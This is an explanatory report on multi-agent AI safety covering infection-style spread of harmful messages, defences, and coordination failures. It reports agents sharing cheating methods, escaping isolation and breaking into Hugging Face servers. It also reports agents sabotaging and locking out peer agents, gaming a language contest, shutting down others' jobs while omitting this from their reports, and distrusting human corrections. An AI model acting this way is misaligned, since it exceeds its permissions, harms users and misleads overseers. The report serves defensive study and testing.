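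*Agents of Chaos*, a live study by Shapira and colleagues, comes closer to real use. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, talked to people and other agents on the chat service Discord, and could rewrite their own instruction files. They passed on both libellous claims and unsafe practices. The set-up was unusually permissive because it went against the agent software's advice to keep untrusted people out of such channels. But people started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduled tasks that let them act alone. More independent agents could spread such claims and practices much faster.

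### Defences and what they cost

In the example with 1,000 agents, the infection dies out if β falls from 0.8 to 0.2 or if γ rises from 0.1 to 0.4. It also dies out if three quarters of the agents become immune, because most of an infected agent's contacts are then with immune agents. A marketplace operator could therefore stop an outbreak without every participant's cooperation, if the agents mix widely.

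The easiest way to lower β is to warn the agents. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions, the agent became almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had evolved specifically to overcome the warning. Warned agents also often persuaded infected ones to delete the message, which raises γ. But the warning describes a recognisable kind of message, so it may do little against a wrong price or a half-finished transfer, which look like ordinary work.

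*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), as Wu and colleagues summarise it, found that defences which reduce the spread of malicious instructions can also impair collaboration. For example, a negotiation agent that distrusts every unusual message may ignore a genuine warning that a supplier has gone bankrupt. Testers should therefore test each defence on both harmful inputs and unusual but legitimate requests, and report the two results together.

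Cutting contacts between agents does no harm when they have no reason to communicate. In a study of public software for testing agents, Wu and colleagues found that one program's default settings let two supposedly separate test environments exchange data over a network. Turning off the receiving environment's network access closed the path without disrupting its local work. But when agents are supposed to cooperate, cutting links also reduces the useful information they share.

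Raising γ means getting rid of infections sooner. Shortening the agents' memory does this, but it also makes them forget harmless images sooner. When Gu and colleagues reduced the album from ten images to two, the infection typically took about 23 rounds instead of 18 to reach 90% of the agents. Other researchers have released a "cure", a second image that spreads faster than the harmful one and displaces it. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* that cured agents choose the cure over and over. The harmful output stops, but the agents' conversations become nearly identical, which defeats the purpose of having many agents.

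Their alternative has each agent simulate several conversations, in different roles, before it has a real one. A healthy agent chooses different images for different roles, while an infected one keeps choosing the same image. If the variety of images falls below normal, the defence deletes the newest images or, for an older infection, repeatedly splits the album to find the image responsible. This reduced the highest share of agents ever infected from over 95% to below 5.47%, and the variety of the conversations stayed close to normal.

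The method requires no training, but the simulated conversations take computing time. It also relies on infection making an agent's behaviour monotonous. It might therefore flag a healthy payment agent that processes invoices all day, and miss a jailbreak that leaves most of an agent's behaviour unchanged.

### Spread that no attacker started

In July 2026, a plan to break into another company spread among OpenAI's agents, although no outsider had planted it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which the agents were supposed to work in isolation, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Some agents that were stuck on their tasks found they could leave messages in a service that supplied software to all of them. They turned it into a message board, shared ways to cheat and reached the internet. Eventually they broke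 into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack.

A rare event is enough to start something like this because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the chance of at least one harmful idea grows with the number of opportunities. If each decision an agent makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something harmful, at least one of 10,000 independent decisions will do so 63% of the time. Removing the result may not help for long. When OpenAI rebuilt the software service, it wiped an earlier message board without realising its importance, and agents set up a new one the same day.

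The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they influenced one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its assignment, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In OpenAI's account, another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took the post as permission. METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

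However, that figure does not measure peer influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, those that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. They may also have made the same choice independently because they faced the same obstacle, as 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The board also supplied stolen credentials and working methods, so some agents may have joined because they now had the means, not because others encouraged them. Agents that cited their peers may have been justifying what they would have done anyway. Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

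An experiment could separate these explanations. Agents would receive the same impossible tasks with an empty board, a board that contains only technical information, or a board that also shows other agents going ahead. The difference between the last two groups would measure the influence of peers. If the difference is large, developers should focus on teaching agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, which OpenAI has begun to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions, however, that agents trained to resist their peers may hold too firmly to their own goals. If the difference is small, rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible would do more good, and OpenAI is also working on this.

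## Testing whether agents fail at work they share

Agents can fail together even when nobody attacks them, but safety tests seldom look for this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that they concentrate on outside risks, such as malicious requests and prompt injection. To find the other failures, a tester can ask whether a system's agents have conflicting orders, whether they draw on a shared resource, and whether they rely on one another's knowledge or checks.

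### Do the agents have conflicting orders?

Suppose the firm's finance department tells one agent to move all orders to supplier A, while its IT department tells another to move them to supplier B. Each agent finds its changes reversed and has to guess why.

Anthropic tested a similar conflict in August 2026, after seeing comparable behaviour in real use. Three copies of one model each had to migrate the same backend (the server side of an application) from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language and did not know at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

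Every model quickly took the other agents' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, or all three accepted a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

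Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 was not restrained throughout. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before they reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. Developers want agents that overcome obstacles without help, but the same skill lets an agent overcome another agent it works with. To hold back, an agent must also recognise that the obstacle is another agent with its own instructions.

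A truce may not serve the principals either. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. No user had agreed to this. A tester should therefore record how the episode ended, what damage was done before the settlement, and whether the agents asked a person.

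Sometimes an agent takes a resource from a party that cannot resist. *ClashBench* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.5 that had to start a training job and found the processor in use. The agent shut down the program using the processor, started the job, and reported only that training was running. An agent on Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get the room, and it also left the cancellation out of its report. To catch such omissions, testers have to compare an agent's report with the log of its actions.

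Agents do not always sabotage one another when they can. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents compete for jobs, agents could cheaply spoil a job, but only one did, four times in total. Anthropic's agents may have escalated because each kept finding that its work had been undone.

An operator can make escalation harder by withholding administrator rights, which many of the lockouts relied on. It can also keep a register of who is changing what and require an agent that finds an existing claim to stop and ask. This causes some delay, but the firm's two departments would learn of their disagreement before either agent had cancelled an order.

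### Do they draw on a shared resource?

In what economists call the commons problem, a shared resource can run out even though each user acts sensibly in its own interest. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one takes 12, it gains two tonnes immediately, but all five share the loss of four tonnes from the next month's stock. If all five take 12, they empty the lake in the third month. Each has then caught 32 tonnes in total, compared with the 120 it would have caught in a year at 10 tonnes a month.

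GovSim, a 2024 simulation, gave language-model agents a task of this kind. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models preserved the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term effects. Those models are now old, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

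Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon flooded the system with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. This caused a denial of service, though no one was attacking the system. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic attributes such failures partly to how alike the agents are. In another experiment, 30 agents running the same model started a coding project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. If one such agent decides to send requests faster, the others probably will too. A cap on each agent's requests would prevent the flood, but somebody would still have to decide whose jobs matter most.

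Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied how well agents make such decisions. They compared a coordinator (a single agent that serves every user) with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing the machines that test code before a release, urgent patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a joint order or booking.

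| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of completed work, as a share of the optimum | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code release: value of code released, as a share of the optimum | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
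| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the joint orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as for only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. In the computing budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the joint bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the request was in its context at that moment only about half to two thirds of the time. In the clinic, teams often failed for reasons other than missing information. When Opus 5 teams missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent held all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases.

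A group can also score well while its agents harm individual users. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it. Testers should therefore report what each user got as well as the group's score.

No single remedy worked everywhere. With the computing budget, adding a team lead that was told to maximise the value of the work helped at every team size, and teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call. This raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. Letting only a lead place the joint order did little, but software that blocked the order until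 the agent had read its messages did help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed episodes, it honoured the request in 73% of them with the block and 46% without it.

Replacing the team with a coordinator would avoid many of these problems, but it is not always possible. Rival firms are unlikely to entrust their price limits to the same agent, and a coordinator that holds everyone's secrets can leak them all. Even a team lead has to be appointed, and in an open environment nobody has the authority to do that.

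### Do they rely on one another's knowledge or checks?

Suppose four of the firm's agents must choose between suppliers B and D. All four know that B is cheaper and delivers faster. Each also knows a drawback of B that the others don't, such as that its laptops fail a security requirement or that its warranty excludes batteries. Together these facts make D the better choice, but the agents will choose B if they discuss only what they all know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile and have studied it in human groups since the 1980s.

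Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investments and property, with 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed each choice and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so groups on most models did worse than chance after their discussion.

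An older study, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), found that across 15 models, groups of agents averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. Larger groups gained less from talking. When the experimenters made every agent disclose all it knew at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a subset of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could reason from the facts but had not shared them.

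Agents achieved much of this gain without full disclosure by following a common protocol. In each of two rounds, every agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80% this way. The firm could use this protocol among its own agents, although sharing more facts creates more opportunities for leaks.

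Agents also rely on one another to notice mistakes. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that teams pursued business goals more successfully than single agents but followed ethical guidelines less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause. Its main experiments compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and each coder built one.

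One job was a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on a different job, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

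Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's job. Teams on the sepsis task were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

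Reviews by colleagues, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models a little. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not bring teams up to the level of single agents. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. With this remedy, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

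The remedy has two drawbacks. Catching more sepsis cases means treating more patients, at $4,000 each. A lead agent that can change everything is also the one an attacker would most like to control. The firm could reduce this risk by letting its lead stop any payment but not start one.

### Three checkers with the same blind spot

The firm might prefer to have three agents check every invoice and to pay only if none of them objects. Suppose 200 invoices a year contain an error and each checker misses 10% of them. If the checkers' misses are independent, all three miss an error with probability

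0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%, which is one bad payment every five years. If they all miss the same errors, 10% still get through. Such a correlated failure would mean 20 bad payments a year, as many as with one checker.

Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

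To see what this would mean for the invoices, suppose that in a share ρ of cases all three checkers reach the same verdict, and that otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between their errors is then ρ. If each misses a share p of the errors, the chance that all three miss one is

ρp + (1 − ρ)p³ = 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.001 ≈ 5.6%.

That is about 11 bad payments a year. Two checkers would let through 6.0%, so the third adds almost nothing.

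Evidence is mixed on whether using different models reduces shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as models from the same developer. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were also much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models from different developers shared only 16–21% of their errors when checking agents' work.

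A second model can also help simply because it is a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. One review by that model in a fresh session and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model.

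The firm should therefore measure how much the checkers' errors overlap instead of inferring it from the developers' names. It can plant errors in a few hundred old invoices and count how many all three checkers miss. It may gain more by replacing one checker with ordinary software that compares the invoice with the order, which is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a language model. However, independent checkers raise more false alarms. If each wrongly stops 5% of good invoices, three of them will together stop about 14%.

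### Asking a person

A person can settle conflicting orders or a doubtful payment, and in many of Anthropic's truces the agents asked for human help. But people cannot review everything, so the firm should have them review only large payments and disagreements that the agents have no authority to resolve.

The person's answer also has to bind the agents. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents on models from different developers work together. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it did not exist, they thought the people were trying to deceive them. A purchasing manager's refusal should therefore block the payment in software instead of just being sent to the agents as a message to consider.

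### Are groups of identical agents a fair test?

Most of these experiments used agents that all ran the same model, which may exaggerate the problem. Anthropic itself expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude. This objection is strongest for failures like the flooded job queue, where the agents all chose the same bad strategy.

It is weaker for the other failures. Conflicting orders and unread messages do not depend on the agents being alike, and a mixed group may find it harder to agree on a truce. Variety can also cause miscoordination, as with the two copies of GPT-3.5 that had learned different driving rules. The agents in the AI Village were a mixed group and still trusted consensus too much. In a game there, one agent admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced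 the logs, but the denial was so confident that the group began to doubt its own records. The Village is not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show whether mixed groups fail less often.

Some real systems also consist of identical agents. The firm should test the combination of models it plans to use and repeat the test when a supplier or developer changes one of them.
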